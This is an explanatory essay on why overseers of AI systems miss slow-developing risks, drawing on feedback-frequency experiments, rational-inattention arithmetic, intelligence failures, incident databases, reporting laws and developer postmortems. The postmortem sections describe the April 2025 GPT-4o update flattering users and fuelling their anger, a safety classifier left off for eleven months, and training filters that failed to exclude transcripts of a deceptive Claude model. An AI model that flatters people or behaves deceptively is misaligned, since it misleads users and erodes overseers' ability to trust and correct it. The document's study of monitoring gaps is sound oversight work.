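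Much of the other evidence is less directly about oversight. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot, and some of their accounts of tedious supervision come from personal blogs and an anonymous Reddit post. They also cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that people took shortcuts, but not that they took more of them over time. The final step of the argument is that training on careless approvals could make agents harder to check. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

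Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work, such as doctors, who can lose the ability to find growths unaided. An overseer at a chatbot company never wrote the chatbot's replies, so the skill they could lose is recognizing trouble in logs and charts. They would probably lose it only if they handed that work to an AI too, as some security operations centers are starting to do with alerts.

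An overseer responsible for a fleet of agents might have little choice but to depend on summaries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than people can meaningfully review, and warns that this can begin long before any visible failure. The idea comes from a risk management framework, not an experiment. If it is right, people overseeing large fleets would see few individual actions, so the choice of what to put on the screen would matter even more.

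## How frequent updates and urgency change priorities

A live dashboard differs from a weekly report in both how much it contains and how often it updates. Suppose two overseers receive the same figures, one every minute and the other every Friday. An ideal reasoner would do at least as well with the live version, because they could ignore any useless updates. Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez (2016), in *The performance effect of feedback frequency and detail*, set out this argument formally and then tested it on working people. Their results and several others suggest that people sometimes do worse with frequent updates.

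### The same data, more often

*Is timely information always better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) reports four experiments in which people managed a shop's stock. In the first, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, 76 students ordered a perishable product over two 30-day games. Demand varied at random within a fixed range, and students couldn't keep unsold stock for later. Some received a report and placed an order every day, and others every three or six days, but all of them saw the figures for each day. Those with daily reports earned less, particularly when demand varied a lot, and they seemed to give too much weight to the previous day.

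This habit can be costly. Suppose a shop buys an item for $1 and sells it for $2, and daily demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Ordering 50 every day is best and earns $25 a day on average. A manager who orders the amount customers wanted the day before earns only $16.67, because yesterday's demand doesn't help predict today's. Ordering the average of the past six days' demand earns $23.61.

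The students who received daily reports also placed more orders, so the experiment can't show whether the reports or the extra decisions worsened their results. A live dashboard probably increases both, since each update gives overseers another chance to react.

Casas-Arce and colleagues studied 800 plumbers, painters and other tradespeople who worked for a Spanish company that arranges home repairs for insurers. For three months, the company told them either weekly or monthly how many of their customers were dissatisfied. Some received only the total, and others received a list of the jobs concerned. The detailed monthly reports produced the best results, though only about 100 people received them. Neither weekly group did better than the group that received monthly totals.

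The results suggest that the weekly groups gave too much weight to the latest report. Some workers might have stopped trying after a bad week put their monthly bonus for satisfying customers out of reach, but the weekly groups also did worse in the first week of a month, when everyone had a fresh chance at the bonus, and especially after a bad report. Each weekly report covered only that week, however, and anyone who wanted a longer view had to search through old emails. Casas-Arce and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the latest report could be a bias or a sensible response to limited memory, and that they can't tell which from their design.

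They also acknowledge that most earlier studies found benefits from frequent feedback. *The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance* (Lam, DeRue and colleagues, 2011) found that more frequent feedback helped up to a point and then made performance worse. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes an inventory experiment by the economist Cary Deck in which people received feedback every few seconds and made better decisions than participants in earlier studies.

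Deck's participants had more to learn from because they saw hundreds of outcomes instead of a few dozen, while Lurie and Swaminathan's students saw the same 30 days in smaller pieces. An overseer who adjusts a jailbreak filter may benefit as Deck's participants did, because hundreds of results can arrive in one shift. But more frequent screen updates don't shorten the time it takes for a year-long trend to develop.

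None of these experiments included a slower task that people could neglect. Northcraft, Schmidt and Ashford came closer by having people do four simple tasks at once, each with a different kind of feedback. Casas-Arce and colleagues, who describe this experiment, count it among the studies in which frequent feedback improved performance. If people improved on one task partly by taking time from the others, live feedback on alerts could similarly lead overseers to spend less time on slow risks.

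### Judging results one round at a time

In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, Gneezy and Potters (1997) found that investors take fewer risks when they see their results more often. Participants decided how much to bet in each of nine rounds. A bet had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it, for an average gain of about 17 percent. One group chose a bet and saw the result every round. The other group, which set its bets for three rounds at a time and then saw all three results together, bet more.

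The usual explanation is myopic loss aversion, in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and judge their results over too short a period. A single bet loses money two times in three, but three equal bets taken together lose money only if all three fail, which happens 30 percent of the time.

Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, repeated the experiment and five variants with 2,245 students. In the original version, students who decided three rounds at a time bet 0.45 standard deviations more. The difference was 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations in the variants, most of which used smaller, more realistic gains and losses. In the most realistic variant, the difference was 12 percent of the money available. Beshears and colleagues had earlier found no effect with realistic returns, but Schwaiger and colleagues found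 one with the same returns.

Other experiments had similar results. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), the investors with the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. In *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment* (Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters, 2003), traders paid more for risky assets when feedback and chances to change their investments were both less frequent.

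All of these people were choosing how much to risk, which is a different problem from choosing what to watch. But overseers also judge results over some period, and the choice of period matters for them too. Suppose the invented chatbot's group of users with personal troubles grows by 2 percent a week, and each day's count also varies at random by about 5 percent. An overseer who compared each day's count with the previous day's would see a rise only 52 percent of the time. Weekly averages would show a rise 77 percent of the time, and four-week averages would show one nearly every time.

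### Urgent tasks that pay less

Alerts often come with a deadline, and a deadline can attract people to a task even when it gives them no reason to choose it. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) demonstrated this in five experiments. In one with 124 people, described by the Portland Press Herald, participants chose between writing a product review that earned three chocolates and another that earned five. When the three-chocolate review was due within 10 minutes and the other within 24 hours, 31 percent chose the three-chocolate review. Without the difference in deadlines, 13.3 percent did, according to the marketing newsletter Why We Buy.

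In another version, participants chose an urgent task for a $20 gift card over a less urgent one for $25. The work took only three minutes (Government Executive, 2018), so even the 10-minute deadline left plenty of time. The effect was stronger among people who felt busy (Medical Xpress, 2018), a group that would probably include an overseer with 200 open alerts.

Most people still chose the task that paid more, and direct replications are scarce, if any exist. *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* (Wu, 2024), a master's thesis, found the opposite error in a more complicated setting. Participants played a game in which they ordered tasks with different deadlines and point values. Those who chose tasks as they went gave too much weight to points and too little to deadlines. Those who planned the order in advance came close to the best possible score.

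Both studies showed participants exactly what each task was worth. A dashboard may give an alert a severity score, but a slow trend usually has no score. Even overseers who wanted to put importance first, as Wu's players did, would have to estimate the trend's importance themselves.

### When ignoring the trend is the best choice

Even an unbiased overseer might ignore a slow trend. Rational inattention is an economic theory that people who can't take in everything attend to what they would lose most by getting wrong. *Optimal Sticky Prices Under Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2009) uses it to explain why firms respond quickly to changes in their own costs and customers but slowly to changes in the wider economy. The same mathematics applies to an overseer who tracks both incidents and a slow trend.

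The theory measures attention in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, each bit of attention cuts the remaining variance to a quarter, so k bits reduce a variance of σ² to σ² × 2^(−2k).

Let V₁ be the variance of the incidents multiplied by how much errors about them matter, and V₂ the same for the trend. The overseer has K bits in total and gives k₁ of them to incidents. The expected cost of errors is

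L = V₁ × 2^(−2k₁) + V₂ × 2^(−2(K − k₁))

At the best split, moving a little attention either way gains nothing. This happens when the two terms are equal:

V₁ × 2^(−2k₁) = V₂ × 2^(−2(K − k₁))

Writing r for V₁/V₂ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂(r) = 4k₁ − 2K, so

k₁ = K/2 + (1/4)log₂(r)

If incidents and the trend matter and vary equally, r is 1 and each gets half the attention. If r is 16 and the overseer has one bit, the formula gives incidents 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 bits, more than the whole budget. The trend's share can't be negative, so incidents get the full bit and the trend gets none. Even then, the remaining error about incidents matters four times as much as the error about the trend, so the overseer has no reason to shift any attention to the trend.

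With a budget of K bits, the trend gets none whenever r is at least 2^(2K). This cutoff is 4 for one bit and 64 for three. At r = 16, a three-bit budget would give the trend half a bit. An overseer with more time or fewer alerts might therefore start watching the trend without any change of attitude.

In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's main example, firms give 96 percent of their attention to their own conditions and 4 percent to the wider economy. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt set the attention budget at three bits so that the firms would choose nearly ideal prices, and they offer no independent evidence of how much attention real managers have.

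The formula also assumes that each reading is unrelated to the one before. A slow trend is easier to follow because an old reading remains a good guide. For one highly persistent quantity in the model, one bit of information cuts the remaining variance to about 1/32 of its original value, instead of 1/4. Persistence can increase or reduce the attention a quantity deserves, depending on the numbers.

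### How the review period changes the answer

The ratio r depends on the period the overseer is thinking about. If the number of incidents varies independently from day to day, the variance of the total over T days is T times the daily variance. If the trend moves at a steady but unknown rate, it moves T times as far in T days, so its variance is T² times as large. A ratio of 16 for one day therefore becomes 16/T for a review of T days. With one bit of attention per review, the best split changes completely:

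| Period reviewed | r | Bits for incidents | Bits for the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 days | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 16 days | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 days | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 64 days | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 365 days | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |

An overseer who decides each morning what to monitor based only on that day will never look at the trend, even if they make the best choice every day for a year. Someone reviewing the whole year should use the entire bit of information available to them on the trend. Outages still need fixing on the day they happen, so the result supports adding scheduled reviews to live monitoring rather than replacing it.

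The reversal happens only if the trend usually keeps its direction. If it moved up and down at random, its variance would grow in proportion to T, the ratio would stay at 16, and an overseer would give it no attention even in a yearly review. A trend toward slightly more flattery with each release of a model would keep its direction, but some changes in how people use a chatbot may not.

The daily overseer neglects the trend partly because they ask only what has changed since yesterday. An overseer who asks how far the trend could have moved since they last looked has more reason to check it as time passes. After three days, the variance of the trend's movement is nine times as large, while the variance of one day's incidents is unchanged. The ratio of incident variance to trend variance falls from 16 to about 1.8, well below the cutoff of 4, so the trend is worth some attention.

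### Telling a bias from a short horizon

A biased overseer and a sensible one with a short horizon can look the same, since both spend the day on alerts and don't open the trend panel. An experiment could tell them apart by separately varying how often the screen updates and the period over which the overseer is responsible for results.

| Change | If the cause is bias toward live updates | If the cause is a short horizon |
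|---|---|---|
| Slower updates, same period of responsibility | More attention to the trend | No change |
| Same live screen, responsibility for the whole year | Little change | More attention to the trend |

The test would need to keep all earlier readings on screen, so that limited memory couldn't explain a difference. It would also need incidents that do no extra harm when the response is delayed, because otherwise faster updates would be useful in themselves. If both changes shifted attention, both explanations would be partly right.

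A short horizon can't easily explain Lurie and Swaminathan's result. All the students were playing for profit over the same 30 days, and Casas-Arce and colleagues note that the reports included past decisions. A short horizon also can't explain why people chose fewer chocolates for the same work. These experiments are evidence that the bias exists, but they don't show how much of an overseer's neglect of slow risks comes from it.

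A company whose dashboard logs when overseers open each panel could use those records, without running an experiment, to study why overseers favor the live screen. Suppose they open the trend panel more often in the weeks before a quarterly review, while alerts keep arriving at the usual rate. They can evidently leave the live screen when their job gives them a reason to, which suggests that a short horizon explains their usual focus on it. If they know the review will cover the trend and have time to look at it but still don't, bias becomes the more likely explanation.

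## What gets reported upward: daily intelligence and AI incident reports

An overseer who notices a slow trend usually can't change the product alone. The finding has to reach managers, executives or regulators, normally through a report with a fixed form. Many reports list events and describe what happened, when, whom it affected and what the staff did about it. A slow trend is hard to report in this form because it has no single date.

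How often a report comes out also affects what goes into it. Suppose executives at the company behind the invented chatbot receive a regular brief covering any issue that has affected at least 1,000 more people since the last edition. The group of users with personal troubles starts at 100,000 and grows by 2 percent a week.

| Edition | Growth since the last edition | In the brief? |
|---|---|---|
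| Daily | About 280 people | No |
| Weekly | 2,000 people | Yes |
| Quarterly | About 29,000 people | Yes |

The daily brief would still omit the trend at the end of the year, when the group was gaining almost 800 people a day. An outage that affected 50,000 people for an hour would appear in the next morning's edition. The editors apply the same rule to both, but because the brief is daily, they judge the trend one day at a time, and each day's increase is too small to qualify.

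### Current intelligence and strategic warning

Intelligence agencies have struggled with this problem for decades. Current intelligence covers the day's events and immediate needs, and its best-known American product is the President's Daily Brief. After the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a presidential commission examined them. Its 2005 *Overview of the Report* described them as buried under "an avalanche of demands" for current intelligence.

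*Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) defines strategic warning as noticing important changes in the level or character of a threat and telling policy officials in time for them to reconsider how ready the country is. Tactical warning is shorter-term and is meant to establish when, where and how an enemy will strike in a particular incident.

In a later paper, Davis (2003) gives the example of a friendly government that analysts consider safe because its army is loyal. An analyst doing strategic warning would ask what could make that judgment wrong, and might follow the tone of church sermons, informal newsletters and the price of rice. A small change in any of these would rarely appear in a daily brief.

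Looking for slow risks only loosely resembles strategic warning, which also covers sudden attacks that have become more likely and often concerns adversaries who are hiding their plans. But AI overseers and strategic warning analysts share a dilemma. If they wait for firm evidence, they may warn too late for anyone to act, and nobody may believe them if they warn without it.

### How daily reports crowd out long-range work

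Several reviews concluded that daily intelligence reports had displaced deeper work. After the intelligence failure on Iraq, the government hired Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, who were former senior intelligence officers, to study what had gone wrong. In *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (2005), they described the shift from long-term, in-depth research to short products that directly supported policy as perhaps the most significant change in analysis since the Cold War.

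In a crisis, analysts mostly wrote memos, briefs and items for daily publications. They covered many subjects one after another but didn't combine them into a picture of how Iraq worked as a country. Kerr and colleagues believed a broader view might have made the gaps in the evidence more obvious. The fast, steady flow of answers also made the agencies look more knowledgeable and confident than was warranted.

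The presidential commission's chapter on *Analysis* describes how this happened. Managers and analysts repeatedly complained that they had no time for long-term research. Agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they produced, which made short items the measured task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense. One analyst said an office with nothing in the President's Daily Brief had a "bare" cupboard. In a case the commission called unusually dramatic, another analyst, who worked on Iraq, gave up long-term research and then stopped reading his daily intelligence reports. He left a junior colleague with no expertise in Iraqi weapons to pick out the interesting ones.

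The same chapter has the most direct evidence that a report's format can exclude a subject. Strategic work on military matters and weapons proliferation was difficult or impossible to fit into the daily publications, because technical assessments seemed too cumbersome and the briefers, who were not technical specialists, would have had trouble answering the president's questions about them. Some of this work reached senior officials by other routes, but the commission thought analysts probably took its absence from the main publication as a sign that the agencies valued it less.

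Analysts also spent much of their time looking for something to report. The commission cites a 1994 study in which analysts scanned 200 to 300 documents in two hours each day to find the ones worth writing about. That left 24 to 36 seconds per document. At that speed, they could easily have missed a document that mattered only in combination with fifty others.

Davis recalls that tactical and strategic work at the CIA were roughly balanced through the 1980s, if one defines both generously. The budget cuts of the 1990s seemed to fall much harder on strategic warning and in-depth analysis, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agencies moved still more analysts to tactical work.

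These accounts agree, but they come from insiders and official reviewers looking back, mostly after failures. Davis points out that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a scorecard of successful strategic warnings. The commission put further statistics on how research was crowded out in a classified report, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect was. A regular slot for long-range warnings wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Davis reports that one senior policymaker was indignant about warnings that seemed to exist to meet weekly deadlines and quotas.

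### Why small pieces fail to change a view

Even analysts with time to think can miss a gradual change if they receive the evidence in small pieces. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a CIA book on how analysts reason, illustrates this with a series of drawings in which a man gradually turns into a woman. People who see only the middle drawing are equally likely to see a man or a woman. People who start at the man's end keep seeing a man long after a newcomer would see a woman, and those who start at the other end make the opposite mistake.

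Heuer argues that this happens because people fit new information into the picture they already have, so an analyst new to a country sometimes notices what colleagues with ten years' experience have overlooked. He also describes an experiment in which blurred photographs slowly came into focus. The more blurred the first image was, and the longer people looked at it, the clearer it had to become before they recognized the subject. They seemed to form an early guess and then need much more information to abandon it than to form it.

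Some simple arithmetic shows what is lost. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country is preparing for war, which means odds of 1 to 9. Every week brings a report that is 1.3 times as likely to appear if the country is preparing as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, Bayes' theorem gives the odds after n of them:

odds after n reports = (1/9) × 1.3^n

One report raises the chance from 10 percent to about 13 percent, which is hardly worth a paragraph in a daily brief, but twelve reports raise it to 72 percent. An analyst who explains away each report and starts every week at 10 percent again will never get above 13 percent, because this analyst, like the three-sigma alarm, does not accumulate evidence.

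Something like this happened before October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, surprising both Israel and US intelligence agencies. In their own review, which Heuer quotes, the agencies blamed "incremental analysis." They said analysts had often hastily compared the day's material with the previous day's, then written items "in assembly line fashion" without considering the accumulated evidence as a whole.

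Heuer also notes that demand for analysis is greatest in the two or three days after an event. Analysts must then give a diagnosis before much evidence has come in, and once they have put it in writing, both they and their agency have an interest in defending it. Event-driven reports can therefore leave out a trend and also lock in an early interpretation that makes the trend harder to see later.

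The theory applies only partly to AI overseers. Heuer extended experiments on pictures to the work of analysts and acknowledged that the results might not carry over. Much of an overseer's evidence is also numerical, so software can put a year of it on one chart. An analyst in 1973 had to combine very different kinds of reports by judgment. The danger is probably greater for evidence that is hard to plot, such as complaints, odd transcripts and remarks from support staff.

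### Wrong assumptions and ignored warnings

Many intelligence failures have causes other than the daily brief. The commission's *Overview of the Report* says that analysts made most of the fundamental errors on Iraq before, not during, "a few harried months in 2002." They had very little good intelligence, assumed that Saddam Hussein was still hiding weapons, and explained away evidence to the contrary. With more time, they might have made the same mistake in longer reports.

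The failure to foresee Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 followed a similar pattern. For a year, analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. According to Davis, they assumed that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran. Hardly anyone examined this assumption because nearly everyone shared it.

In other cases officials made little use of accurate analysis. Kerr and colleagues found that the agencies, drawing on regional expertise built up over years, had correctly forecast how Iraq's ethnic and tribal groups would react after Saddam's fall. These forecasts had little or no effect on policy, while officials accepted the mistaken analysis of weapons. The forecasts also show that analysts still produced some good long-range work despite the pressure for daily products.

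The public record suggests that before September 11, intelligence agencies warned clearly and often that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely. Davis concludes that officials received and believed this strategic warning but did not take measures that matched the threat. Acting would have cost money, inconvenienced the public and upset powerful interests. AI companies may respond the same way to a well-documented slow harm if reducing it would also reduce use of their product.

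This counterargument is strong, and official reviews may understate it. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so it was bound to find more fault with analysts than with policymakers.

But a 1999 report by the CIA's inspector general, which Davis summarizes, found that pressure for speed, brevity and decisive judgments discouraged analysts from using slower methods to test their assumptions. The daily format may have helped wrong assumptions survive even where it didn't create them. This history suggests that event-based reporting on AI can keep a slowly developing risk from reaching decision-makers, but that reporting the risk doesn't ensure they will act.

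### What AI incident databases collect

Much of what the public and policymakers learn about AI harms comes from incident databases. The largest one described in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project started in November 2020. By October 2025 it contained more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added that year. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that also draws on the news.

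The AI Incident Database relies on journalists, and this affects which harms it includes. Hoffmann warns that it contains too many cases that grab attention or relate to current debates. It probably contains too few cases of what she calls integration harm, in which an AI system does damage because of where and how an organization uses it, without malfunction or ill intent.

Some harms hardly appear in incident reports because they don't happen as separate incidents. Hoffmann's examples include students relying too much on AI and AI companions damaging people's relationships, both close to the slow risks in this reference. Some database entries come from news stories that combine many related cases, so a story about fifty people with the same growing attachment to a chatbot could turn a slow harm into an entry. But someone would have to find those people first, and Rao and colleagues list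 poor sharing of information about incidents among the problems common to every kind of AI monitoring.

Counting the entries doesn't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three things that a raw count combines:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose use of a chatbot doubles, each conversation becomes half as likely to cause harm, and a well-publicized lawsuit doubles the share of harms that reach the news. The count of reported incidents doubles (2 × ½ × 2), although the total amount of harm is unchanged. If the lawsuit then fades from the news, the count could fall back while the harm continues.

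The paper proposing the framework tests it on conversational AI and self-harm, and concludes that meaningful analysis is possible even with today's imperfect public data. Incident records can therefore help people study a slow risk, provided they separately estimate how much the AI is used and how often incidents are reported.

### A test against California's crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based database against a more complete record. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. They must also report how many miles their cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared these reports with the AI Incident Database.

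The researchers borrowed the idea of phases from epidemic monitoring. A type of incident can be absent so far, rare, expanding rapidly, persistently common without effective controls, common but controlled, or rare and controlled. They used the same statistical rules to assign each month a phase, first from the database and then from the DMV's collision counts.

The two sets of labels matched in 15.3 percent of months. Because some labels were much more common than others, chance alone would have produced matches in 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance was achieved:

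κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correlation between the monthly counts was also low, at 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting never produced a statistically significant correlation.

The kappa compares labels for whole months, not individual crashes, so it doesn't measure the share of crashes the database missed. The labels could not match in the 54 percent of months when the database had no incidents, because the DMV recorded at least one collision every month. In the remaining months, they matched about a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance, but the database was still a poor guide to the DMV's record. The study's stated total is 85 months, but its dates,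 January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74.

The result on lasting changes in the level of incidents is more useful for slow risks. The researchers' software found five such changes in the DMV's data and three in the database, and only two appeared in both. The database did not show the changes in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. It lost much of the trend in crashes even though crashes are acute incidents. A harm without separate incidents would probably leave an even weaker trace.

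Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed almost flat, while incidents per million miles driven seemed to fall. The decline could easily be chance (p = 0.274), but nobody could have looked for it without mileage figures. Overseers of a chatbot need a similar figure, such as the number of conversations or active users, to tell whether a rise in incidents means the chatbot is becoming more harmful or is just being used more.

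Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can extract more from the database than software can. By reading its reports, they identified Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in the state in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as turning points. But they read the reports themselves and did not test an independent panel, so this illustrates the idea but isn't strong evidence for it.

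Their second case shows that a database can sometimes reveal a lasting change before the raw count does. Reports of deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) surged in 2023. After adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, the researchers found that the level of reports had already risen in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. No official record exists to confirm the date.

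A trend can also become news if someone states it plainly. Abraham and colleagues write that the AI Incident Database published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening "on an industrial scale" and called the post a study. Journalists were evidently willing to cover a pattern without a single dramatic event, but the episode also shows how quickly an informal judgment can gain authority.

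### What the law makes companies report

New laws require some AI developers to report harm directly to governments, which could reduce dependence on news coverage. Nearly all of these duties apply only after an event has occurred.

| Rule | What must have happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A "serious incident": a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach |
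| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident, as above | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident," such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours |

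The EU's duty for the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Their developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for them. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027.

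Slow risks have the best chance of qualifying under the EU's definition, which includes harm an AI system causes indirectly. The code of practice counts serious harm to mental health as well as physical health. If months of reliance on a chatbot ended in a suicide or a severe breakdown, the developer might have to report it, but by then the slow risk would have become an acute incident. If a chatbot led a hundred thousand people to each see their friends a little less, that would probably not qualify, because none of them would have suffered serious harm.

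Drift could qualify without a sudden event. Suppose a hiring system becomes slightly less favorable to older applicants with each update. The total difference might eventually amount to illegal discrimination, and so breach fundamental-rights duties. The company could report this only if it were measuring the difference, and it might be hard to say on which day the breach began. Loss of skill in checking AI output would be the hardest to report. If a doctor who had come to depend on AI missed a cancer, investigators would have to show that the AI had contributed to the mistake by weakening the doctor's skill over several years.

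California's definition is much narrower. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a *single incident*. It must also involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Suppose one in a thousand of the invented chatbot's 280,000 troubled users came to serious harm in a year. That would be 280 people, more than five times California's threshold, but the definition would exclude them because they were harmed in separate incidents and by a danger it doesn't cover. In the EU, the same harm could produce up to 280 reports, if the company managed to connect each case to the chatbot. A regulator would then have to notice the pattern across them.

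Lawmakers have sensible reasons for starting with events. A company can tell when a 15-day deadline begins, and a regulator can check whether the company met it. A duty to report "growing dependence" would be much harder to enforce. Europe's yearly platform assessments show how much a company can leave out when the law doesn't specify what to count.

California's law does require one regularly scheduled report. Large developers must give the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer could report a gradual change in this summary before any incident occurred, but only if the change made a catastrophe more likely.

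## What AI developers' own records show

Developers' own postmortems are the closest thing to direct evidence about AI overseers. Most of them explain what the monitoring tools showed, what was actually wrong, how people found out and how long that took. Laws and news coverage reveal little about what an AI company's staff saw before a harm became an incident. But nearly all the postmortems come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose what to disclose, so they can't show how often monitoring fails.

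### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI tests each new version of ChatGPT's model in several ways before releasing it. Offline evaluations score the model's answers to fixed sets of questions. In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talk to the model, a step they call a "vibe check."

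OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the test results for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers, however, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that impression alone, and it chose to launch.

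The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause this. One change rewarded the model during training for thumbs-up ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so it was a poor way to detect the problem.

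OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and spent the next two days monitoring early usage and user feedback. By Sunday, this monitoring had made clear a problem that tests before the launch had missed. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The decision to launch supports part of the claim about dashboards, because OpenAI had favorable numbers and an unfavorable impression, and it went with the numbers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of one answer, so it may miss harm that flattery causes over hundreds of answers.

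But the testers' warning was vague. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. In the postmortem, OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If, for example, one update in 20 is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of bad updates and 30 percent of good ones, an uneasy feeling would mean a 12 percent chance that the update was bad. That might still justify a short delay for a product with 500 million weekly users, but launching was not absurd. OpenAI has since promised to let such impressions block a launch.

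OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. That October, the company published an estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show heightened attachment. At that rate, about 750,000 people would have shown it in April, and no launch test would have revealed whether an update was likely to increase that number.

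### Eleven months without a classifier

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with the models and rate their answers. This gap involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the company's August 2026 Risk Report.

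A single flag, meant only for internal use, caused the gap by turning off both the blocking and the logging. Staff therefore received no alerts from these platforms, just as they would have if every conversation had been harmless. The article doesn't explain how Anthropic eventually noticed.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations touched on knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it now thinks it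 more likely that other problems of this kind exist.

Judging from these figures, the gap could have been visible. The 1,197 transcripts average between three and four a day. If they had arrived at random, about 3 percent of days would have had none, and the chance of any given three days in a row having none would have been about 1 in 45,000. Red-teaming comes in bursts, and the original classifiers might have flagged different messages, so the real pattern would have been less regular. Even so, a chart of flags from these platforms alone would probably have looked wrong within weeks. On a chart of all Claude traffic, three or four missing flags a day would have made no visible difference.

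A slower review also missed the gap. In February 2026, while the classifiers were off, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible." According to The Next Web, the company had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it has since raised its assessment for February to low. A periodic review is unlikely to reveal that a monitor is off if reviewers assume that every monitor is running.

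Another of Anthropic's safeguards failed for even longer. In 2024, researchers published tens of thousands of transcripts from an experiment on deceptive behavior in a Claude model. Anthropic set up filters to keep these transcripts out of its training data, because models can learn to imitate the text they are trained on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August report, quotes the company's admission that the filters had not worked "for several model generations without anyone noticing." Staff discovered this while investigating worrying behavior in a recent model. Anthropic now suspects that all its production models with a knowledge cutoff after December 2024 learned from at least some of the transcripts.

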